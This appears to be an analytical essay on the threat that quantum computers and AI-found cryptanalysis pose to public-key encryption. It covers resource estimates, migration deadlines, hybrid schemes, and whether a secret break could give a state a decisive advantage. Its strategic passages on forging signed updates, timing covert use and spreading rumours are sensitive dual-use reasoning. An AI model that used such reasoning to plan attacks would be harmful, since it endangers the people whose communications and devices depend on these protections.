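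Common RSA keys use numbers 2,048 bits long, whose periods are far too long to find by listing remainders. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. Reading the qubits gives only one of those values, at random, so the machine can't output every remainder. Shor's algorithm makes the possibilities interfere like overlapping waves, so that results unrelated to the period mostly cancel out. An ordinary computer can then work out the period from what remains. The same approach solves the discrete logarithm problem, so it would also break elliptic-curve cryptography and Diffie and Hellman's method.

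Symmetric ciphers such as AES have no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, finds an n-bit key in about 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2^n. For a 128-bit key that is 2^64 steps. An ordinary computer doing a trillion steps a second would finish that many in seven months, but the steps of Grover's algorithm are slow and have to run one after another. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the controls of a fast quantum computer take ten microseconds to react. Even if each step took no longer than that, the search would last nearly six million years. A million machines sharing the work would be only a thousand times faster. Using a 256-bit key would raise the quantum attack to 2^128 steps.

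### The machine it would take

Qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into one more reliable logical qubit. This error correction accounts for most of the resources needed to run Shor's algorithm, and researchers have reduced those requirements quickly. The 2019 estimate in the table below comes from *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). Craig Gidney of Google lowered that estimate in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), then worked with Babbush on elliptic curves. The October figures come from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026).

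| Date | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
| October 2026 | RSA, 2,048 bits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| October 2026 | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 29,588 | About an hour |

The lowest figures depend on the most optimistic assumptions about hardware. Most of Pappalardo's team work for Alice & Bob, a French company that develops cat qubits, which resist one of the two main kinds of error. For their RSA figure, they assume that a qubit goes about a hundred years without that kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If it went only an hour, they would need about 45,000 qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives 19,000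 to 26,000 qubits for elliptic curves, using single atoms as qubits. Its authors own shares in a company developing such machines. Babbush and colleagues assumed hardware closer to a much larger version of Google's existing processors.

They also withheld the details of their attack, as Anthropic and OpenAI later did. But they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check a claim without learning the secret behind it. The proof shows that they have a circuit of the stated size that gave correct answers on 9,000 random tests of the main calculation. Anthropic and OpenAI's statement of 5 December included nothing outsiders could check in this way.

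No existing quantum computer comes close to breaking RSA or elliptic-curve encryption. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the best ones at 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. Their error rates are an even bigger obstacle. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026), Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues tested error correction on Helios, a 98-qubit computer made by their employer, Quantinuum. Their logical qubits made about one error in every 3,600 two-qubit operations, whereas breaking RSA takes billions of operations without an error. In July, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation that they said ordinary computers could not match. According to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026), it used 468 T gates, a type of operation that takes especially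 large resources to protect from errors. The attack on elliptic curves needs at least 70 million operations that take even more resources. The largest number factored by running Shor's algorithm on a real quantum computer is 21, according to the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026).

Experts expect a code-breaking quantum computer sooner than they used to. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) found that specialists put the chance of one within ten years at 19 to 34 per cent, depending on how their answers are read. A year later, the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gave 28 to 49 per cent. The 26 people who answered work in the field and may be too hopeful about it, but they answered before the sharp reductions of 2026. There is no comparable forecast for a mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers.

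### Harvest now, decrypt later

A state can start collecting messages before such a machine exists. It records the encrypted traffic, including the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on a key, and decrypts that traffic once it can break the encryption. This is called "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA says adversaries are already doing this, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

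Michele Mosca, the Canadian mathematician who co-wrote the 2024 survey, gave a simple test for who is in danger. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. The data are exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose a foreign ministry's cables must stay secret for 25 years, replacing its encryption will take 5, and the current encryption will be broken in 10. The secrecy and replacement periods add up to 30 years, well over 10. A rival that records a cable today can read it in ten years, when it still has 15 years to stay secret. A cable sent in five years, just before the ministry finishes the change, will have 20 years left when the break comes. Changing everything overnight would not protect the cable recorded today. Only messages that need protection for less than five years are safe whenever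 they are sent during the changeover.

If the rival has already broken the encryption, z is zero and the test fails for every message worth keeping secret. The rival can read each new cable as soon as it intercepts it, until the ministry finishes the change five years later. It can also read any cable it stored from the past 25 years that was encrypted with the broken method. The threat therefore covers today's military orders, the kind of message that made Ultra valuable, as well as long-lived secrets such as the names of spies. The ministry may not know whether this has happened, because a state with a secret break has every reason to let others think z is ten years.

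Switching to quantum-resistant encryption sooner reduces the number of new messages at risk, but the ministry cannot protect messages that have already been collected, just as Moscow could not protect the Venona telegrams. It can only make their contents less useful, by changing a password or withdrawing an agent, and some secrets cannot be changed.

Each connection has its own key, so a collector must usually break connections one at a time. At 18 minutes each, the quantum computer that Babbush and colleagues describe could break about 80 a day, a tiny fraction of the traffic on a busy network, so the collector would need to know which connections were worth breaking. An attack that ran on ordinary computers would be easier to use on a large scale if each break took little computing, but nobody has published how much computing it would take to exploit the weaknesses found in 2026.

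Signatures contain no secrets that a rival could record now and decrypt later, so a country can wait longer to replace them, as long as it finishes before a rival can forge them. The danger of forgery, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls "trust now, forge later", is greatest for equipment that stays in service for decades. A satellite that checks software updates with a built-in key might accept a forged update years after everyone else has stopped trusting that type of signature.

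### How far the change has got

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, ML-DSA and a second signature scheme, SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA relies on hash functions instead of lattices, so it should remain secure if the other two are broken, but its signatures are much larger.

The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, sets the main American deadlines for civilian agencies. The Office of Management and Budget issued its instructions, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, two days later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set its dates in 2025, and National Technology News lists them in *NCSC sets out timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*.

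| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| US national security, new purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| US national security, older equipment | Phased out by 2030 |
| US civilian agencies, most important systems | End of 2030 for keys, end of 2031 for signatures |
| US civilian agencies, everything else | 2035 |
| Britain, plans and inventories | 2028 |
| Britain, most urgent replacements | 2031 |
| Britain, everything else | 2035 |

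The executive order's 2030 deadline covers only the most important federal systems, although Otto reported that the order had moved the deadline for the whole federal move to quantum-resistant encryption from 2035 to 2030. Google has set itself a target of 2029. The European Union wants critical financial infrastructure to switch by 2030, according to Allianz's *Cracking finance*.

Web browsing is furthest ahead in the move because a few companies control most of the software and update it automatically. In October 2025, Cloudflare announced that more than half of the traffic people sent to its network used post-quantum key agreement. That figure covers the link between users and Cloudflare, but not the link from Cloudflare to a website's own server. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advises that most people need to do nothing beyond installing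 updates.

Website certificates are taking longer. An ML-DSA signature takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256, and a site usually sends several signatures each time someone connects. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out that nobody can issue new certificates before setting up the authorities that sign them. It also found a shortage of approved products. By September 2026, only 16 implementations of the new methods had the certification that federal buyers require. The think tank warned that agencies would cause failures if they took "immediate" to mean installing the new methods on equipment that can't yet run them.

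Embedded and military equipment will probably take longest to convert. A radio or an industrial controller may have too little memory for the larger keys, or no safe way to receive an update. Its owner may also expect to use it for twenty years. DiMolfetta reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Owners of that equipment will have to replace it, isolate it or accept the risk.

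### Who stays readable longest

These differences create a period in which some states are protected and others are not. Suppose one state secretly breaks 256-bit elliptic curves and finishes replacing them in its own systems in 2030, while its rival finishes in 2035. For those five years, the first state can read the rival's new messages without worrying that someone else will find the same weakness and use it against its own systems. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 14 per cent, the rough average from the known mathematical secrets, there is a 47 per cent chance that nobody else finds the weakness in those five years. Even if someone published it, the rival would still need years to replace the equipment that takes longest to change.

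Whoever holds the break therefore gains from every delay on the other side. It could encourage delay by keeping quiet and replacing its own systems on what looked like an ordinary schedule. The NSA did the opposite in December 2026, when it published an advisory that gave foreign governments the same warning as American ones. The June executive order also directs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's methods. If they do so promptly, the United States will lose much of whatever it could gain from breaking the old ones.

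An agency that finds a weakness today has a strong reason to disclose it if its own government is exposed. Once that government has moved to quantum-resistant encryption, keeping the weakness secret is much less risky for it, although its allies and many of its citizens may still depend on the old method.

Countries' plans also vary widely. GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* shows New Zealand following NIST, Japan monitoring it and Malaysia developing its own algorithms. China began asking for proposals for its own standards in 2025. A national algorithm protects a country from any weakness in NIST's methods, but fewer outsiders are likely to study it, and AI has so far made its largest gains against ciphers that few people had studied. Separate standards also make it easier to keep a break secret, because a state that found a weakness only in its rival's algorithm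 would have no systems of its own to protect, just as Britain had none that depended on Enigma.

### Could the new standards hide a weakness?

Replacing a broken method doesn't help if one party has already broken its successor. A method can fail suddenly, as SIKE did after it had looked like a strong candidate to become a NIST standard. The idea behind SIKE dated from 2011, and NIST advanced the scheme to a fourth round of review in July 2022. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke it. The attack combined a theorem from 1997 with extra information that SIKE's users had to publish to make the system work. Any mathematician who had seen the connection earlier could have kept it secret.

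ML-KEM is a safer choice than SIKE was. Far more people have studied the lattice problems it relies on, and the AI-found results of November 2026 did not produce a practical attack on it. But those results showed that researchers had missed something about structured lattices for years, so nobody can rule out a better attack known only to a government or a laboratory.

A deliberately planted weakness is less likely. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual EC, which the NSA had promoted. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict its output. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after the Snowden leaks had strengthened suspicions that the NSA held such a number. ML-KEM, by contrast, came from an international team of academic and industrial researchers through an open competition, and it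 has no such unexplained constants. The NSA would be taking an enormous risk by requiring ML-KEM for America's own secrets if it knew of a natural weakness in the algorithm.

### Hybrids and the ability to swap

Hybrids offer some protection against a hidden weakness in the new methods. When a browser connects to a website, according to OMB's memo, the two sides agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then mix the two to produce the key for the traffic. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic in combination with Curve25519. The 2022 attack on SIKE did not expose that traffic, because Curve25519 was still protecting it.

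OMB allows hybrids but calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap", because more code brings more mistakes and agencies will have to remove the old half later. The German and French cybersecurity agencies have recommended hybrids. Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed Curve25519, has campaigned against internet standards that would let software use ML-KEM alone. Bernstein's side has the better argument as long as the old half is sound, since an elliptic curve adds very little overhead to a connection.

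The discoveries of 2026 weaken that argument. The most common hybrid on the web pairs ML-KEM with Curve25519, one of the curves that outside cryptographers suspect AI has broken. If they are right, anyone who knows the attack only has to break ML-KEM, so the hybrid no longer protects against a hidden weakness in the lattice mathematics that ML-KEM relies on. Curve25519 still protects against everyone else, so there is no security reason to remove it. A better pairing would combine two post-quantum methods based on different mathematics. The Dutch government's list of recommended methods already includes Classic McEliece, which relies on error-correcting codes and descends from a system published in 1978. Its public keys are hundreds of kilobytes long, which is too large for many uses.

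Since any of these methods might fail, OMB also wants agencies to be able to swap one for another quickly, an ability engineers call cryptographic agility. Administrators should be able to change the algorithm in a settings file instead of waiting for new software, and key-management systems should handle several types of key. The two ends of a connection also need a way to agree on a method they both support, but an attacker who interferes with this negotiation may trick them into choosing an old, weak method. The Logjam researchers did this with servers that still accepted 512-bit primes. Agencies therefore have to switch off the old methods as well as add new ones.

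With enough agility, a government could respond to a published break in days or weeks, about as fast as a wartime navy could issue new keys. Once a secret break was discovered, its holder would have little more to gain except from stored traffic. But someone has to notice the break first, and Germany's investigators never did with Enigma.

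## Could a secret AI break give one state a decisive advantage today?

A state that broke its rival's public-key encryption today might keep reading new messages for years, because the rival would need that long to replace the encryption. Whether this would be decisive depends partly on what "decisive" means. Historians of Ultra ask whether it settled a battle, a campaign or the war. People who write about advanced AI often mean much more. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to give its holder "complete world domination". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against a race to build superhuman AI, sets an intermediate standard, under which a state seeking a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power would have to undermine that power's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

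### The case that it could

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind the strongest claims. Once AI takes over the work of improving AI, the argument goes, the leading state pulls so far ahead that nobody can catch up. It then uses its AI to invent new weapons and defences, until it can neutralise any adversary quickly and at little cost. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if progress were fast enough. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

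This reasoning leaves open which weapon would do it. Mitre (2025) suggested one to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drawing on a paper he had written with Joel Predd, his colleague at the think tank RAND. He warned that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that it made possible a "splendid first cyber strike". The enemy would then be unable to launch a cyberattack in return, though Mitre did not claim that it would also be unable to launch missiles.

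*Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) calls AI decisive already, and says the best AI is "built, owned, and rationed in the United States" for now. It cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview succeeds about 73 per cent of the time at expert-level hacking exercises. No model could finish these exercises before April 2025. AI's hacking skill has clearly grown very fast, but a hacking exercise is very different from a war. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) claims more modestly that AI could make cyberattacks far more useful for military purposes such as supporting an invasion. Ultra gave similar support to the Normandy landings.

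AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that AI could become especially good at codebreaking. A program can check at once whether an attack has recovered the key, so developers can train a model by rewarding its successes, as they have in mathematics and programming. They can start with weakened ciphers and move to harder ones as the model improves. Human experts are also scarce. The main archive for cryptography papers received only about 2,300 in 2025, and perhaps a few hundred people work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. In August 2026, researchers who had used AI published an attack even on Classic McEliece, whose basic idea had held up for nearly fifty years. Their preliminary estimates put the computation needed below the security level NIST requires.

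According to the article, intelligence agencies will probably keep quiet about any break they learn of. It also cites a NIST estimate that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to come into general use, which would give the holder of a secret break plenty of time to exploit it.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that setting AI agents to work on a problem can be cheap enough to make sense even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. The search that broke HAWK cost about $100,000. Suppose a search for a break in a more important system cost the same and had a 1 per cent chance of working. A hundred such searches would cost $10 million, and if they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent. They would not be fully independent, since copies of one model tend to miss the same things, but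 a large state could easily afford thousands of searches.

### What a forger could do

Ultra let the Allies read German orders. An attack on elliptic curves could also let a state forge messages and software, because many digital signatures depend on the same mathematical problem as encryption. An attacker who worked out a manufacturer's private key could sign any update, and devices would accept it as genuine.

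Forging signatures could take far less computing than reading messages on a large scale. Each connection has its own key, while a manufacturer may use one key for years to sign every update to millions of devices. Suppose breaking one key costs $1 million. Reading a thousand connections a day would cost $1 billion a day, but breaking one signing key for $1 million would let a state forge updates for every device that trusts that key. If the weaknesses of 2026 are as expensive to exploit as Valsorda suspects, forgery may be the only way to use them against many targets at once.

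A false update would also get around sound encryption. Once a device has installed it, the attacker can read messages before the device encrypts them, or shut the device down at a chosen moment. Codebreaking could therefore enable the kind of cyber strike that Mitre described. An attacker who can forge signatures can also pose as a server and read traffic that both sides thought they had protected with ML-KEM. This danger will last for some years, because most organisations are replacing key agreement before signatures. But the attacker has to interfere with the connection in real time, so this attack does not work on recorded traffic.

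Sending false orders to troops would be the most dramatic use of a secret break but probably not the most useful, because an officer who receives a strange order can check with the headquarters that supposedly sent it, and a single query could expose the whole operation. Anyone with the day's Enigma key could also have sent false orders, at the same risk.

A forged update is harder to notice, and Flame passed as a Windows update for about two years. But a forged update leaves a file behind. If investigators find a valid signature on software the maker never issued, they know someone has either stolen the key or broken the method. Reading messages leaves no such evidence. Forgery therefore has lower stealth, and Axelrod and Iliev's timing model implies that the holder should save it for higher stakes, such as the first day of a war.

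Forgery also has a more lasting remedy than eavesdropping. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world he called Minicrypt, in which an eavesdropper can defeat any method that strangers use to agree on a secret key in public. AI Frontiers takes seriously the possibility that we live in Minicrypt. Digital signatures would still work there, because they need only a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and mathematicians have found many that seem to qualify. A state that moved to hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA would probably be safe from forgery even if AI broke every kind of public-key encryption.

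### Sorting the intercepts

Many of Bletchley's staff worked on messages that others had already deciphered. A person reading one message a minute would read 480 in eight hours, so a million messages a day would take about 2,100 readers who knew the language. AI models can translate all the messages, pick out names and places, and compare these with older messages and other files. They would have greatly helped with Venona, since the FBI spent years matching cover names to people.

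Finding the few messages that matter is much harder. Suppose they are one in a million, and a model flags 99 per cent of them and only 0.1 per cent of the rest. From a billion messages it would flag 990 of the 1,000 important ones, along with about a million others. Only about one flagged message in a thousand would be worth an analyst's time. A second, more careful search by a better model would leave fewer to read. But if each key takes a lot of resources to break, the state can't read a billion messages. It has to use outward signs, such as who is talking to whom and when, to choose which connections to break.

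Commanders would still have to believe the intelligence that an AI break gave them. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes a RAND report on future warfare, which found that the fog of war might thicken even if AI can process intercepted signals faster than any human analyst. One possible reason is that an enemy can also use AI to fill its own channels with plausible false messages. More decrypts also don't guarantee better decisions, as the Allies found in the Ardennes.

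### Objections and replies

A state that finds a secret break may not be the only one to have it for long. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, and Chinese models may be only 90 days behind. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, calls the first mover's advantage in AI-driven hacking "significant but perishable". Public research also removes some weaknesses before anyone can exploit them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis, because the world is choosing its new cryptographic methods now. He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all of them.

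Defenders of the idea can answer that one state could still gain an advantage after another makes the same discovery. If China found an attack on 256-bit curves three months after the United States did, and told nobody, each could read whatever the other had not yet protected, and the one that replaced its old systems faster would have the advantage. China may also be more than three months behind. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* argues that Chinese models match Western ones on well-defined coding tasks but not in the most advanced reasoning. It also points out that anyone can download these models, so once they catch up, many states will have the ability at the same time.

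The most valuable messages may also use ciphers that the attack doesn't affect. A state can design secret algorithms for its own use, or send symmetric keys by courier so that there is no public-key exchange to attack. Outsiders don't know how much traffic is protected in these ways. AIAIAI.FYI's *NSA, CISA and ONCD say AI firms disclosed crypto findings* (2026) reports that the NSA aimed its December warning at owners of classified and military networks, so some sensitive American traffic probably lacks this protection. China's public-key standard, SM2, normally uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so a general attack on such curves would probably work on it too. Less secret messages can also be very useful, as the routine reports of Japanese convoys were to American submarines.

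A state would still have to intercept the traffic and have forces that could act on it, and Keegan's argument that force counts for more than knowledge applies here too. Mitre himself told the senators that, judging by military history, adopting a new technology well matters more than inventing it first. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that cyberattacks have caused a lot of damage and even deaths but have achieved few strategic objectives. It also cautions against relying too much on that record, because the main rivals wanted to avoid escalation while these methods were developing, and their restraint may explain the small results. That is a fair point, but it also means that claims about a decisive cyber advantage have not been tested in the kind of war they assume.

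Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that, to prevent retaliation, a state would have to destroy almost all of its enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines at once. Decrypted messages might help to locate some of them, but submarines on patrol seldom transmit. If the enemy has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one, the chance of sinking all ten is 35 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, there is about one chance in ten that at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. An attack on public-key methods would also not reveal the codes that submarine crews keep on board to check launch orders.

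Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could make submarines and mobile launchers much easier to detect, but that advantage would come from better sensors, not codebreaking. A stronger reply is that nuclear states still fight smaller wars. Britain had nuclear weapons in 1982 but used ships, aircraft and infantry to retake the Falklands. If two states fought over an island and neither was willing to use nuclear weapons, a secret break could decide who got it.

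### Facts and definitions

Part of this dispute is about what "decisive" means, and new evidence about ciphers would not settle that part. Someone who uses Bostrom's definition can accept everything Hinsley said about the convoys of 1941 and still deny that Ultra was decisive, because it didn't give Britain control of the world. By that standard, or the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, codebreaking alone almost certainly can't give a decisive advantage over a state that can keep a few nuclear submarines hidden. It could still be decisive in the right war by the standard historians apply to Ultra.

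Evidence could also settle how soon a second laboratory finds the same weakness, how much it costs to break one key, and how much military traffic still depends on the affected methods. The NSA and the AI companies must know more than the public about the cost of an attack, but they have good reasons not to publish what they know. The speed of AI progress also matters. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive advantage if advanced AI spread gradually, like the technologies of the Industrial Revolution.

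Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* suggests asking, among other things, what materials a proposed route to such an advantage needs and how others could counter it. Codebreaking has the advantage of needing only computers, whereas a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Its weakness is that everyone already knows to counter it by replacing the cipher.

### Ultra, Venona and the 2026 findings compared

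The table below applies the five conditions for a break to matter, then adds who held the secret and how quickly the victim could respond. The last column is based on the assumption that the weaknesses are in 256-bit elliptic curves, which nobody has officially confirmed.

| | Ultra | Venona | 2026 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the holder intercept the messages? | Yes at sea and in the desert, rarely in France before 1944 | Yes, by radio and from cable companies | Probably, for a state that taps internet cables |
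| Could it read them in time? | Often within hours or days | No, usually years late | Unknown, because the cost of an attack is secret |
| Did users understand and trust them? | Usually, once commanders knew the source | Slowly, because of gaps and cover names | No known use, though AI could help with translation |
| Could they act on them? | Yes, with fleets, aircraft and armies | Partly, but never in court | A major power could, the companies could not |
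| Was the victim unaware? | Yes, throughout the war | No, Soviet agents reported it in the 1940s | No, the companies announced the findings |
| Who held the secret? | The British and American governments | The British and American governments | Two companies and the US government, which briefed Britain |
| How fast could the victim change? | New keys in days, new machines in months or more | New ciphers in 1948, too late for old messages | Months for a browser, up to 2035 for some equipment |

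The 2026 findings look more like Venona than Ultra, because the possible victims know something is wrong but can't protect messages a rival has already stored. Unlike Moscow in 1948, they will also leave some new messages exposed for years. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the findings to read a real message.

### What suspicion does

A rumour can end a codebreaking advantage even if nobody reveals the method. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that during the rumours and warnings of late 2026, bitcoin plunged, shares in cybersecurity companies soared, and even experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. An American official had to tell people that they did not need to hoard food. According to Geo News, Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, sped up their move to newer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their deadline forward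 from several years away to the first half of 2027, even though the public still did not know which algorithm was weak.

The decision to change a suspect cipher can be written as a simple rule. Let q be the chance that someone has broken it, L the loss from keeping it if they have, and C the cost of changing it. The owner should change it if

qL > C

For the German navy, C was high because it would have had to replace thousands of machines during a war. Governments today must replace their public-key methods anyway, so C is only the extra cost of doing it sooner. If L is 100 and C is 5, a suspicion of just over 5 per cent is enough to justify switching early. The holder of a secret break therefore has to prevent rumours as well as leaks, and someone else's discovery may start a rumour.

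A state that had broken nothing could also deliberately start rumours of a break, which might make its rival spend billions on a rushed, error-prone change of encryption. A state that had secretly broken a newer method could spread doubts about an older one to push its rival towards the method it can read.

Suspicion could also make a war more likely. Mitre warned that states might act on what they think a rival's AI can do, and that a misjudgement could lead them to strike first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see a serious danger in the belief that the first state to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. China will be watching closely for signs of such a lead, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A secret break is very hard to rule out, because inspectors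 can't check what another country's mathematicians know the way satellites can count missile silos. A state also has no way to prove that it lacks an attack, although it could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has one.

A government that thought its rival could read or forge its orders might let local commanders fire without waiting for permission, or attack before it lost control of its forces. But codebreaking alone should cause less panic than other wonder weapons, because the threatened state can respond more safely by sending keys by courier that same day and starting to replace its public-key methods. Frelinger and Mueller recommend this sort of response to AI in general, with states making their own systems tougher so that a rival gains less by striking first. New encryption is especially suitable because it doesn't threaten other states.

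### Can a company keep the secret?

Bletchley's staff kept quiet for almost thirty years, though during the war Cairncross told the Soviet Union about their work. VandeHei writes that the AI companies' secret "held for months", but they confirmed the weaknesses within a week of the leak from OpenAI. They have so far kept the method secret, and the method matters more to an attacker.

This kind of secret is hard for a company to keep. It has customers, investors and competitors, and its researchers, many of them foreigners, normally build their careers by publishing. Geo News reports that if the NSA's proposed rules took effect, American AI companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign employees or limit important research to Americans. Unlike Britain, which never relied on Enigma, the companies also use the encryption they have found weaknesses in. They therefore have to replace their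 own systems, and outsiders can see them doing it.

Spies can now also steal the AI model used to find a break. They could then run it on the same problem and many others without knowing in advance where the weakness is, whereas stolen papers on a wartime break would have revealed only that break. VandeHei points out that the companies are responsible for their own security. But they have fewer occasions to reveal the secret by using it, since they don't have to reroute convoys or shoot down enemy aircraft.

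The government can press AI companies to stay silent. According to VandeHei, the administration has already rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". AI Frontiers had suggested in September that a laboratory that broke public-key encryption might be sworn to secrecy and the public might never know. This was half right, because the public learned of the weaknesses but not the details. A company could probably hide a method for months, and perhaps for a year or two if competitors were slow. It is much less likely to keep the existence of a discovery secret for years.

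The NSA could keep a break secret more easily if it made the discovery itself. It would not need a company to agree to stay silent, and its staff already have security clearances. Some of its best tools have long been highly classified, so a break it found with its own models might never become public.
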